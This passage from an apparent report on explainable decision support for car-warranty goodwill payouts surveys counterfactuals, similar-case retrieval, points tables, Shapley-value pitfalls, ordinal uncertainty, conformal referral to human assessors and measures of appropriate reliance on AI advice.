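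An assessor who chose 50% when the system recommends 80% needs to know what small change to the claim would lower the recommendation to 50%. The answer might be one missed service. If the assessor noticed in the attachments a missed service that the dealer left off the form, that explains the disagreement. If no small change lowers the recommendation to 50%, the cause is probably not a borderline fact, and the assessor should look for information the model never received or ask whether the two figures reflect different interpretations of the policy.

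A customer who received 50% needs a search for changes that would raise the payout, limited to facts that the file may have wrong. A service missing from the file qualifies if the customer still has the invoices. Learning that lower mileage would have raised the payout may help the customer understand the decision, but they can't act on it.

The dealer can easily change one input, the share requested. An assessor should know if a request for 100% would have produced 80% instead of 60%, because this shows the cap determined the figure. A dealer who learned the same thing would ask for more next time. Ehyaei and colleagues worry about a similar effect in lending, where many applicants who follow the same advice end up competing with each other. If every dealer asked for 100%, a company with a fixed goodwill budget would have to tighten its policy for everyone.

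An altered file should also describe a car that could exist. Oliveira and colleagues give the example of a young person with large investments. A similar case here would be a one-year-old car with 200,000 km. The model has seen few such cars, so its output for one is close to a guess. Oliveira and colleagues' program, P2CE, rejects improbable files with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data. An unusual file ends up alone after only a few splits.

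Oliveira and colleagues also show the user several answers. They score each answer by the average size of its changes, its largest change and the number of facts changed, and keep those that no other answer beats across these measures. One answer might change a single fact a lot, while another might change three facts slightly. Trying every combination is impossible in practice, because ten values for each of BMW's 26 facts would give 10²⁶ files to test. P2CE uses SHAP values to estimate which groups of changes cannot reach the target and skips them. It handles only yes/no decisions, so a goodwill version would need a separate search for each step.

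Once the program has run the model on the altered file, the counterfactual is a true statement about the model. Choosing which counterfactual to show is harder. "One missed service" and "60,000 km more" might each lower the recommendation to 50%, and an assessor who sees only one may overestimate its importance.

### What did colleagues decide on similar requests?

Past decisions are more concrete for the assessor than an imagined car. Chen and colleagues' lending system retrieves them from about 10,000 credit applications by homeowners. The program first finds a short rule that fits the current applicant and for which the model makes the same prediction about every past applicant who satisfies it. One such rule covers 700 people with a poor outside risk rating and heavy use of their credit limits, all of whom the model classifies as high-risk. The program then shows the five people satisfying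 the rule who share the most characteristics with the applicant.

In one example, the model had rated all five as likely to fall seriously behind on their payments, but only four had done so. The predictions had to agree because the rule includes only people with the same prediction.

A goodwill version would show what assessors granted, since nobody knows the outcomes. It should include cases that don't match the recommendation as well as those that do. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of using similar cases. Showing one with the predicted answer justifies the prediction, while showing the most similar case for each possible answer leaves the choice to the person. An assessor deciding between 50% and 80% could see the closest past requests that received each percentage.

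The program also needs a definition of "similar". A common one is a weighted distance between two files *a* and *b*:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = √( Σ *w*ᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² )

The weight *w*ᵢ determines how much a difference in fact *i* matters. Suppose the current request concerns a gearbox failure at 90,000 km. One past car had the same failure at 120,000 km, and another had a faulty window at 90,000 km. The first car is closer if the defect has a high weight, and the second car is closer if mileage has a high weight.

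A model's measure of similarity can be useless to people. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell butterflies from moths with 97.5% accuracy. They then asked people to classify the same images with the help of two labelled photographs, the butterfly and the moth that the classifier's internal measure placed closest to each image. People were right 60.5% of the time with these photographs and 77.5% of the time with randomly chosen ones. The photographs the classifier selected often didn't look to people like the image they were classifying.

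To fix this, Liu and colleagues collected 4,000 judgements about which of two images looked more like a third. They then trained another classifier both to match these judgements and to name the insect. People shown this classifier's neighbours were right 95.3% of the time. On chest X-rays, people without medical training detected pneumonia with 79.1% accuracy using the new neighbours, 63.8% using the ordinary classifier's, and 65.9% using random examples.

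Each test used images and only about 30 people per condition, and assessors know far more about repair files than the participants knew about moths. But a carmaker could ask its assessors the same kind of question, such as which of two old requests is more like the current one. Liu and colleagues warn against using one model to choose the examples and another to make the prediction, because the examples would persuade the user without justifying the prediction. The goodwill screen could avoid this by presenting the examples as colleagues' decisions, not as the model's reasons.

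Disagreement among the retrieved cases is also useful. If the five closest requests received 0%, 0%, 50%, 100% and 100%, the assessor can open the old files to find out why. The dealers' comments may explain the difference, in which case the assessor should read the current comment carefully. The dates may show that policy changed, or the similarity measure may have ignored something important. If none of these explains it, the assessors probably disagreed, and precedent can't settle the request. Agreement can also mislead, since five payouts of 50% could reflect a habit of choosing the midpoint.

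### Points tables and curves

With a readable model, the assessor can work out the effect of a change without a search program. *AutoScore-Ordinal* (Saffari, Ning and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that builds a points table for ordered outcomes. The method ranks the available facts by importance, divides each numerical fact into ranges, and fits a cumulative logit model. It then converts the coefficients into whole-number points and adds facts to the table until another one would improve accuracy very little.

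Saffari and colleagues tested a points-based model on 445,989 emergency admissions in Singapore. One table assigns points for eight facts about a patient. A hypothetical patient gets 20 points for at least four hospital stays in the past year, 13 for age, 6 for time spent in the emergency department, 4 for blood pressure, 3 for bicarbonate and 2 for pulse, a total of 48. A second table gives the outcomes of earlier patients with 46 to 50 points: 54.5% survived without readmission within 30 days, 28.9% were readmitted and 16.6% died. Subtracting the 20 points for hospital stays gives a counterfactual in which the patient has 28 points and the figure for survival without readmission is 85.5%.

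To measure accuracy, Saffari and colleagues split the scale at each of its two boundaries. They calculated how often a model gave a higher score to a patient above the boundary than to one below it, and averaged the results. Guessing would give 0.5. The table scored 0.793, and a random forest, a black box made of many decision trees, scored 0.798 with the same eight facts. A cumulative logit model with 35 facts scored 0.815. Limiting the table to eight facts therefore reduced its accuracy more than making it readable did.

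Saffari and colleagues admit that their table will probably never predict readmission, because at every score another outcome is more likely. The decision rule is part of the reason, since the same table would predict readmission for every total from 51 to 65 under the median rule. A goodwill table might likewise never recommend partial payouts if the company always chose the most probable step.

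The table also inherits the assumption that each fact has the same effect at every boundary. Statistical tests rejected that assumption for every fact in the Singapore data, but with more than 300,000 training cases, such tests can detect departures too small to matter.

Points tables treat every case within a range alike, so a car's payout might drop as soon as it passes 100,000 km. *Explainable Ordinal Factorization Model* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the ranges with connected straight lines. Its model, XOFM, draws a line graph for each fact and adds the values to produce a score. For goodwill, the mileage graph might be flat up to 60,000 km and then fall more and more steeply. XOFM can also include the joint effect of two facts, shown as a coloured grid.

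Guo and colleagues compared XOFM with nine other methods on seven datasets with five to eight ordered classes. XOFM had the lowest average error, or tied for the lowest, on all but the two largest datasets. On one of those two, its predictions were off by an average of 0.80 of a class, compared with 0.69 for a neural network. Even that dataset had only 3,302 cases, and the comparison did not include the type of tree model that BMW uses, so the results give little evidence of how XOFM would perform on hundreds of thousands of goodwill files.

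XOFM compares a new case's score with those of past cases, without fixed thresholds, and returns a range of classes that would fit. If a request scored higher than every past request that received 50% and lower than every one that received 60%, the assessor would see "50% to 60%" and could choose. But Guo and colleagues' proof that such a range always exists assumes that past cases with higher scores never received lower classes. Goodwill decisions would violate this assumption, since two assessors can grant 0% and 100% on the same inputs.

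### Learning from invented cases

A model can learn how experts decide from hypothetical cases as well as old files. *A decision support system for liability in civil litigation* (2021), a study from the London School of Economics, describes a model that an insurance company's claim handlers use routinely. Its training data are judgements about the probability of liability in hypothetical road accidents, supplemented by judgements about the weight of the evidence. The model gives its estimate early in a dispute, when the view of who is liable affects how the case proceeds.

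An analyst could use invented goodwill requests to investigate questions that can't be answered from the archive. The analyst could write two files that differ only in the service history and see how much the payout changes. The company could also give ten assessors the same file, whereas a request in the archive normally has one decision. If the ten disagreed, the differences would have to come from the assessors, because there would be no unseen comment or video to explain them. The analyst could also remove the budget pressure.

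The resulting model would be easier to explain, since the company would know exactly which facts the assessors had considered, but it would still be a model of opinion. Assessors might also be more generous, or more consistent, than they are at work, because no customer would be waiting and no money would be at stake.

### Should a company explain a black box or avoid having one?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. She is also one of Chen's co-authors, and their lending system applies this argument. Its model sorts 23 facts about a borrower into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. It uses a small points table to estimate risk for each group, then combines the ten estimates. The user can open any group and follow the calculation.

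In 73.8% of cases, the readable model correctly predicted whether a borrower would fall seriously behind. XGBoost, a widely used black-box method, managed 73.2% with the data grouped into the same ranges and 70.9% with the original numbers. The 0.6-point gap is well within the variation between test runs, so the result shows that the readable model was as good as XGBoost but doesn't show that it was better. Chen and colleagues conclude that in this case a black box has no advantage to make up for its opacity.

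They also argue that post-hoc explanations can mislead even when each one sounds reasonable. A credit agency might praise a customer for using little credit and warn the same customer about having too few accounts. Without the formula, the customer can't tell whether opening another account would help. A readable model is also easier to adjust. If a carmaker decided to be more generous about old cars, it could change the points for age instead of retraining a model and checking what else had changed.

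Readable models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes. No model that Chen and colleagues tested did much better than 74% on their data, so there may have been few complex patterns for a black box to capture. At Booking.com, the cumulative logit model performed much worse than decision trees on inferred ratings, but only slightly worse on experts' ratings. Goodwill payouts are also expert judgements, which suggests that a readable model would lose only a modest amount of accuracy on them, but one comparison isn't enough to be confident.

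For goodwill payouts, a loss of accuracy would also mean only less agreement with past assessors, and some of the disagreements might be improvements, as with smoothed labels.

A model can also be readable in form but too long to read. If XOFM used all of BMW's 26 facts, it would have 26 graphs and up to 325 grids for pairs of facts. But a very short model can be much worse at ranking borrowers by risk. A set of simple rules by another team in the same lending competition predicted 71.1% of cases correctly, but scored 0.62 for ranking, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The model by Chen and colleagues scored 0.81. Their ten groups are a compromise, since a loan officer can start with ten numbers and open only the ones that look odd.

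Many organisations, like BMW, already have a working black box, and replacing it would mean new tests and approvals. But a working black box is not evidence that a readable model would fail. Chen and colleagues report that most teams in the lending competition built black boxes and explained them, although a readable model was possible. BMW has the files it would need to train a points table and measure how much agreement it would lose.

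A readable model would probably help the assessor most in explaining how the system got 80%. It helps less in justifying why a particular fact should count so much, as Idaho's care budgets showed.

### A points table that a language model fills in

The Brazilian labour judge Jorge Alberto Araujo cites Rudin's argument in support of a different design. *Soppia* (Araujo, 2025) presents written instructions for a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, to assess compensation for pain and distress after workplace injuries. Brazilian law lists twelve criteria for these awards, including the intensity of the suffering, the chance of recovery, the degree of fault and any apology.

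The user supplies the facts, such as medical reports and witness statements. The language model gives each criterion a score from 1 to 5, with reasons. A higher score always means a more serious case, so the lack of an apology scores high. The language model multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The chance of recovery has the highest weight, 2.5, and publicity the lowest, 0.5. Raising the score for recovery from 2 to 4 adds 5 points to a total that can range from 14.6 to 73, while the same change for publicity adds 1. The total places the injury in one of four classes, from mild to very severe, each with its own range of compensation. The total's position within the class determines whether the award falls in the lower, middle or upper third of the range.

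A lawyer can challenge any of the weights, and Araujo encourages this. He set them from his own experience as a judge and calls them intentionally debatable. The scores are harder to challenge because they come from a language model, which is itself a black box. The reasons it writes for giving suffering a 4 may not match what led it to choose 4 over 3. Soppia makes the addition readable but leaves the twelve judgements opaque, and a few lines of ordinary code could do the addition without a language model.

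The approach could still help with goodwill decisions, because a language model can read the dealers' comments that BMW's model doesn't use. For instance, it could record whether the dealer wrote that the fault first appeared under warranty, and quote the sentence. An assessor could check that much more easily than a score for suffering.

Araujo uses Soppia in his own work and finds that it helps him organise a decision, but he reports no experiment. He also claims that it can significantly reduce inconsistency between judges. Establishing that would take a trial, for example one that gives several judges the same cases with and without Soppia and compares the spread of their awards. Running each case through the language model several times, with the facts in a different order each time, would show whether its answers are consistent.

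## What can an explanation not tell the assessor?

Suppose the screen shows, "Low mileage and a complete service history support a payout of 80%." The assessor cannot tell from this whether those two facts produced the figure. Even if they did, 80% could be a poor payout, and the model could have given a refusal almost the same probability. An assessor could wrongly take the sentence as assurance on all three points.

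### Checking an explanation against the model

Developers can test whether a feature attribution is faithful by replacing the facts it ranks highest and running the model again. If the recommendation changes no more than when they replace facts at random, the ranking is probably wrong. They can check LIME more directly by comparing the outputs of its simple formula with the model's on nearby files.

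An explanation should also be stable, meaning it stays much the same if developers compute it twice or if the car has driven another 100 km. Kernel SHAP can give different results for the same file because it tries only a random sample of the possible sets of facts. Haas reports that the goodwill explanations passed checks of faithfulness and stability.

Passing such checks offers only limited reassurance. A replacement test can create improbable cars, for which the model's output means little. It also assumes that a fact matters only if replacing it changes the output. In the earlier example, a recent car got a quarter of the credit, but the payout would have stayed above 50% with an older car, so the test would count against a correctly calculated Shapley value. Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. If BMW's model recommends a 50% payout for one car and 100% for a nearly identical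 one, a faithful explanation should change abruptly between them.

Two faithful methods can also disagree. Suppose mileage does not affect a model's recommendation below 60,000 km but lowers it above that. For a car with 20,000 km, LIME would give mileage almost no weight, because small changes in mileage would not affect the recommendation. SHAP could give it a large positive contribution, because the average car has driven much further. Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that explanation methods often disagree about the same model and that practitioners have no reliable way to resolve these disagreements, as Thackshanaramana recounts in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026).

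The disagreement gives a company some freedom to choose the explanation it likes best. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a dishonest provider can manipulate many explanation methods, and that developers can build a model whose explanations always look harmless. Auditors who examine the explanations afterwards may struggle to detect this.

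### A decisive fact with a Shapley value of zero

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a small example in which Shapley values point to the wrong fact. It translates easily into goodwill payouts. Suppose a model uses only the type of defect and the mileage:

| | Low mileage | High mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Engine defect | 60% | 60% |
| Other defect | 80% | 0% |

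The model recommends 60% for a customer with an engine defect and low mileage. The defect is enough to produce this recommendation, because every engine defect gets 60% whatever the mileage. If the four combinations of defect and mileage are equally common, the average recommendation is 50%, and the Shapley values have to divide the 10 points above that average between the two factors.

Knowing only that the car has an engine defect raises the expected payout from 50% to 60%. Knowing only that the car has low mileage raises it from 50% to 70%, the average of 60% with the defect and 80% without it. Learning about the defect then lowers the expected payout to 60%. The defect therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and subtracts 10 if it comes second, for an average of zero. Low mileage adds 20 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 10, so it gets credit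 for the entire increase from 50% to 60%.

The arithmetic is correct, and low mileage counts in favor of a car whose defect nobody has identified. But an assessor who saw "mileage +10, defect 0" would probably check the odometer reading and ignore the defect code. A mistake in the mileage would not change this payout, but a mistake in the defect code would raise it to 80%.

Marques-Silva and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two effects of the decisive fact would cancel. They acknowledge that critics could call some of their earlier examples artificial, and add one in which the output varies continuously. Such examples prove that the problem can occur, but they don't show how often it occurs in a model that uses 26 facts and was trained on hundreds of thousands of files.

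Their remedy keeps Shapley's averaging but gives a set of facts a value of 1 if those facts guarantee the output whatever the others are, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the defect scores 1 and mileage scores 0. Marques-Silva and colleagues also let the user decide which outputs count as the same. If an assessor who had chosen 50% wanted to know only why the payout was above 50%, the defect and mileage would each score one half, since either an engine defect or low mileage guarantees a payout above 50%.

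The new scores do not show whether a fact raised or lowered the payout. Proving a guarantee for a large model can also take too long, so the program checks it only against a sample of files. A guarantee that holds in the sample might fail for an unusual car.

### How much can one explanation reveal?

An explanation can be faithful and stable but still useless. For example, "The payout depends on the contents of the file" is true of every request. Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation gives the reader any information about the model beyond the recommendation itself.

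Günther and colleagues' definition of an informative explanation starts with every model the developers might have built that gives this file 80%. The reader discards the models that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less complex as a group than the original group. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which is higher when the models in a group can fit random labels more closely.

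By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. A deep enough tree can treat almost every file as a special case, so an explanation of one car's payout doesn't show what the model would do with a very similar car. SHAP values become informative if the reader knows the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals are informative if the reader knows a limit on how fast the output can change, but not if the reader knows only that it varies smoothly. BMW's model would exceed any tight limit because it can jump from partial to full payment.

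Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations of complex models are meaningless unless the developer adds something, such as a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for all similar files. This applies most directly to a customer who sees one explanation and cannot run the model. An assessor can learn more if the system can test altered files on request. One such test reveals little about other cars, but tests on several similar cars would show whether, for example, a missed service generally affects the recommendation.

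### Equally accurate models can give different reasons

Two models can make the same recommendations and have different explanations. Thackshanaramana tested pairs of models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets with yes/no outcomes. For each pair, he or she compared the order in which SHAP ranked the facts. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5.

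Explanations usually agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between tree models and linear models. In one illustration, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but the explanation ranks prior convictions first for the tree model and age first for the linear one. In a linear model, a fact's contribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, whatever the other facts are. In a tree model, the effect of one fact can depend on another. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will not remove the difference if the facts really interact.

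Two models can agree on every request and still divide the credit among the facts differently. One model outputs 1, a recommendation of more than 50%, if a car has both low mileage and a complete service history, and 0 otherwise. The other gives 0.6 points for low mileage and 0.3 for a complete history, and recommends more than 50% if the total is at least 0.8. Each model therefore recommends more than 50% only for a car with both. If all four combinations are equally common, the Shapley values for such a car are 0.375 for each fact in the first model, and 0.30 for mileage and 0.15 for the history in the second model's points total.

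In this example, the difference would disappear if developers explained the yes/no decision instead of the score behind it. That might not work with real models, because they agree only on the files someone has tested. SHAP also runs the models on artificial mixtures of files, where they may behave differently.

The study is a single-author preprint that does not cover ordered outcomes, so the 35.4% may not apply to goodwill. Still, a company that replaced its tree model with an equally accurate points table might have to give many customers a different main reason for the same payout. Faithfulness tests would not show which reason is better, because each reason could correctly describe the model it came from.

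### The reasons a language model writes

A language model such as the one in Araujo's Soppia produces its reasons as text, and nothing ensures that the text matches whatever determined the figure. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from another kind of payout. The European Court of Human Rights can award money for suffering and other intangible harm when a state has violated someone's rights, but it has no published formula for the amount. Pu and colleagues gave language models the facts of past cases and asked them to predict the award. In some runs, the models first reasoned through considerations that a legal expert had helped to choose.

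The reasoning often looked plausible while the amount was badly wrong. In a case with 90 applicants, one model predicted €450,000, but the Court awarded €12,500. In another with 195 applicants, it predicted €1,500,000, but the award was €7,500. The model seems to have multiplied a sum per person by the number of applicants, although the Court often sets one amount for the whole case. A reader could agree with every factor in such a text, including the severity of the harm and the number of applicants, without noticing that the model had converted them into euros wrongly.

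Asking for reasoning changed the amounts the models gave. It reduced the average error of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, from €25,438 to €16,266, but raised that of Qwen3.5-Plus, an Alibaba model, from €16,400 to €19,080. Pu and colleagues did not test whether the factors named in the reasoning determined those amounts.

A carmaker could run that test on goodwill requests. If a language model gives a complete service history as the reason for recommending 80%, developers can add a gap to the history and run the file again several times. If the figure stays at 80%, the stated reason was probably not decisive. They should also change facts that the explanation leaves out. If the figure falls whenever the dealer asks for less, but the explanation never mentions the dealer's request, the assessor needs to know about that influence.

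### A faithful explanation of a questionable payout

The human rights cases also show why an accurate description of a model does not justify its output. Pu and colleagues collected 14,575 judgments, trained models on the older ones and tested them on the most recent. The best model, a set of decision trees, was wrong by an average of €9,881. Always guessing the median award from the training cases gave an average error of €11,006, so the model reduced the error by only 10.2%. Pu and colleagues also prompted language models without training them on past awards, and the best of these had an average error of €10,782 when given only the case material. Newer language models might do better, but a faithful explanation of any of the systems tested would describe a weak predictor.

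A model can predict awards accurately and still recommend unjust ones. Pu and colleagues warn that they measure how well models predict the Court's past practice, "not normatively just outcomes". The Court also uses awards to acknowledge which injuries and victims count, and a model can reproduce whatever the Court has overlooked. If judges had long undervalued one kind of suffering, a model that did the same would predict their awards accurately, and a faithful attribution would list that kind of suffering as a reason for a low award.

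The model's inputs include the state that committed the violation, and average awards differ between states. An attribution might correctly show that the state lowered a prediction, but not why. The reason could be bias, or it could be differences between the states' cases. Russian cases, for example, often have many applicants or end without an award. Finding the reason would require comparing similar cases from different states, which an attribution for a single case doesn't do.

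A model can also become more accurate by using information that reveals little about what the person deserves. Pu and colleagues gave two language-model systems the amounts applicants had claimed and the Court's own reasoning about compensation. The systems' average errors fell by about half, to around €8,800, and they identified nearly all the cases in which the Court had awarded nothing. The Court's reasoning often reveals an award of zero, and the amount claimed can act as a ceiling on the award. The experiment added both at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. The dealer's request could play a similar role in goodwill decisions. If a model agreed with assessors mainly because both followed the request, its accuracy would be poor evidence that it had learned to judge the car.

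A recommendation can also differ from the past decision without being a mistake, because several awards may be legally defensible on the same facts. The usual error measure still counts every difference from the actual award as an error. Pu and colleagues suggest that future tests could use ranges. A carmaker could do the same by asking several assessors which payouts they would accept for a request. If they would accept 40% to 60% and a colleague had granted 50%, a recommendation of 60% would need no correction, but one of 80% would need a reason.

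BMW's model agrees with past decisions far more often than these models do. That does not make the goodwill payouts better justified than the Court's awards, because assessors who fall back on 50% out of habit are also easy to predict.

### Why a common measure of uncertainty ignores order

An attribution also doesn't show how uncertain the model's prediction is. The invented request on the five-step scale had probabilities of 0.35, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.30, from the lowest payout to the highest. If the same five numbers are rearranged as 0.05, 0.25, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.05, the median rule still recommends 50%, and the mean payout moves only from 47.5% to 51.25%. But the probability within one step of the recommendation rises from 0.35 to 0.90, because the original order put most of the probability at the two ends of the scale.

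Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is the same in both cases. It is −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability of step *k*, so rearranging the probabilities among the steps does not change the sum. The standard deviation also depends on how far apart the steps are, and it falls from 41 points for the original probabilities to 24 for the rearranged ones.

Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, propose a measure that needs only the order of the steps. It splits the scale at each boundary, asks how uncertain the model is about which side the payout belongs on, and adds up the answers. One version uses the variance of each yes/no question:

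*U* = Σ *P*ₖ(1 − *P*ₖ)

*P*ₖ is the probability that the payout is above step *k*. For the original request, the four probabilities are 0.65, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.30, so *U* is 0.2275 + 0.24 + 0.2275 + 0.21, or about 0.91. The table compares the measures.

| Probabilities on the five steps | Entropy (bits) | Standard deviation (points) | Sum over the splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 1.98 | 41 | 0.91 |
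| Same numbers, rearranged | 1.98 | 24 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 on every step | 2.32 | 35 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 on 0% and 0.5 on 100% | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 |

Entropy is lowest in the last row because only two payouts are possible, everything or nothing. For a customer, that is the greatest uncertainty the scale allows, and the other two measures reach their maximum there. The standard deviation assumes, as regression does, that steps are equally far apart, while the sum over the splits does not. The sum also helps an assessor who has chosen 50%, because its term for "above 50%" concerns the question on which the assessor and the system may disagree.

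### Disputed requests and unfamiliar cars

A model can be uncertain because assessors decide similar requests differently (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it was trained on too few similar requests (epistemic uncertainty). More training files would help with an unfamiliar car but would not end a disagreement among assessors.

To separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, developers can train several models on different random samples of the data. Suppose ten models all give a probability of 0.5 that a payout should be above 50%. All ten outputs indicate that the request is disputed, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If five models give 0 and five give 1, the average is still 0.5, but the models give opposite answers with full certainty, which points to epistemic uncertainty. In both cases the total uncertainty for this split is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty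 of the individual models, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second. The epistemic part is the remainder, which is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

Haas and Hüllermeier tested how well six measures of uncertainty picked out the cases that models got wrong, using groups of ten tree models on 23 public datasets with ordered outcomes. The measures did not differ significantly on total uncertainty alone. When the researchers combined all three types of uncertainty and counted both the number and the size of errors, the sum of variances over the splits did significantly better than the rest. This advantage came from the size of errors, since the measures did not differ significantly in detecting whether a prediction was wrong.

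The datasets had between 74 and 4,898 cases and did not include goodwill requests. Rejecting cases by either kind of uncertainty gave very similar results, so the two overlapped more than the theory suggests. Haas and Hüllermeier also simulated unfamiliar inputs with data from an unrelated source. Measures based on entropy seemed to detect these inputs better than measures based on variance. A goodwill system might therefore need one measure to flag disputed requests and another to flag unusual cars.

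### A set of plausible payouts

The system could show the assessor several plausible payouts instead of an uncertainty score. Conformal prediction is a way to choose them with a known error rate. Developers set aside some past files that the model has not trained on. For each file, they calculate a score for how badly the assessor's actual decision fits the model's output. They then choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and set a cut-off so that about 1 − ε of the scores are at or below it. With 693 files and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 625th smallest score. For a new request, the system shows every payout whose score is at or below the cut-off.

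If new requests resemble the files set aside, then at least 90% of the time the set will contain the payout an assessor would grant. As always with goodwill, "right" means matching an assessor. A change of policy could break the 90% guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over all requests, so the set could be right 95% of the time for ordinary cars and 60% for very old ones. Broden, Simson and Kern propose an audit that repeats the analysis under many different modelling choices and checks how often the sets are right for each group of people.

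Haas applied the method to both layers of BMW's model. The first layer chooses between no, partial and full payment, which have the positions 1, 2 and 3. The system places the request on the same scale by adding the probability of partial or full payment and the probability of full payment to 1. Each category's score is its distance from the request's position. For partial payments, the second layer produces a range of percentages instead of a set of categories.

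This score can fail to distinguish disputed requests from clear ones. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the position is 2.0 and the model gives partial payment a probability of 0.90. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the position is also 2.0, but the model gives partial payment a probability of only 0.10, and refusal and full payment 0.45 each. Both requests get the same set of categories. The sum over the splits would separate them, at about 0.10 for the first request and 0.50, nearly the maximum, for the disputed one. The range of percentages might still be wide enough to reveal a problem, but it describes only the size of a partial payment, not whether the payment should be partial.

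### Which requests should go to a person?

The system Haas tested settles a request without an assessor only if exactly one category remains and, for a partial payment, the range of percentages is narrow enough. It refers all other requests to an assessor, including those for which no category fits well enough. On data from one national market, the system's decisions matched the assessors' about 92% of the time for labour and 90% for parts. When it referred the least certain 30% of requests, its decisions on the rest matched 98% of the time for both. All the decisions it made matched only when it settled no more than about 20% of requests.

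The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Haas and Hüllermeier tried 1,000 combinations of settings and picked the best ones using the same test requests on which they reported accuracy. The error rate also partly controls the workload. With a strict limit on the system's uncertainty, an error rate of 3% or less left more than one possible payout for every request, so they all went to a person.

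Referral changes which requests reach the assessor. Out of 1,000 labour requests, the model's figures would differ from the assessors' on about 80. If the system is 98% accurate on the 700 requests it settles alone, about 14 of the 80 would be among them. The other 66 would be among the 300 it refers, so its recommendation would differ from an assessor's decision on about 22% of the requests that people still see, compared with 8% overall. An assessor who had learned to rely on the system when it advised on every file would need to become more sceptical.

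The system settled requests most readily when it refused them. Haas sees a possible advantage in this, because refusing a payment carries the least financial risk for the company. But letting the system refuse requests would remove customers' current guarantee that only a person can refuse them.

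## Do explanations help people to follow good advice and override bad advice?

Appropriate reliance usually means following a system's recommendation when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Most experiments use tasks with known answers, such as estimating what a flat sold for, so researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice or override right advice. For goodwill payouts, researchers could instead use the range that a panel of assessors would accept. An assessor who followed a recommendation outside that range would have over-relied on the system.

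### Agreement is not the same as reliance

The obvious measure of reliance, how often final payouts match the recommendations, doesn't show whether assessors follow good advice and override bad advice. Suppose an assessor handles 100 requests and would have chosen the system's figure anyway on 80 of them. The recommendations can change the payout only on the other 20, and the assessor follows 10 of those. If the system is right on 10 of the 20, the rate of agreement is 90% whether the assessor follows exactly the 10 correct recommendations or exactly the 10 wrong ones.

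To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) measure how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to right advice, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it when the advice was wrong. Someone who always follows the system scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

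They also describe a measure of automation bias:

automation bias = [*D* / (*N* − *D*)] ÷ [*K* / (*N* − *K*)]

*N* is the number of cases, *D* is the number in which the person abandoned a right answer for wrong advice, and *K* is the number in which the person kept a right answer despite wrong advice. With 100 cases, 6 abandoned answers and 14 kept ones, the ratio is 0.39. A ratio above 1 means that people given wrong advice abandoned right answers more often than they kept them.

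All these measures treat an answer as right or wrong, but an assessor can also move part of the way towards a recommendation. The weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If an assessor would have granted 30%, the system recommends 60%, and the assessor settles on 40%, then the weight given to the advice is (40 − 30) / (60 − 30), or one third. A weight of 0 means the assessor kept the original figure, and 1 means the assessor adopted the recommendation.

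Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) explain in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that the distance between the final figure and the advice cannot replace this measure. Suppose two assessors both grant 70% after seeing a recommendation of 80%. One had chosen 70% from the start, so the weight is 0. The other began at 30% and moved 40 of the 50 points towards the recommendation, so the weight is 0.8. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ignore the signs of the differences, so an assessor who drops from 30% to 20% after a recommendation of 60% scores one third despite moving away from the advice. The signed version above gives minus one third.

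An average weight of 0.5 can come from an assessor who always moves halfway towards the system's recommendation, or from one who adopts half the recommendations and ignores the rest. Only the second could be separating good advice from bad. The weight is also undefined when the assessor's first figure equals the advice. When the two are a single 10% step apart, the assessor can't move partway towards the advice because there is no figure in between.

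### Following too often, or on the wrong requests?

An assessor can go wrong by following the system too often or by following it on the wrong requests. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two errors in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They consider the cases in which the advice differs from the person's own answer, and define the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the person adopts the advice. They then compare the person with two ideal decision-makers who know how likely each answer is to be right. One can follow the advice as often as is best. The other must follow it exactly as often as the person did, but chooses the best cases in which to follow it.

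Suppose an assessor and a system disagree on 100 requests, and one of them is right each time. The system is right on 90% of the 50 ordinary requests but only 30% of the 50 unusual ones. An assessor who always followed the system would get 60 payouts right, and one who never followed it would get 40. An ideal assessor would follow it on all the ordinary requests and none of the unusual ones, and get 45 + 35 = 80 right.

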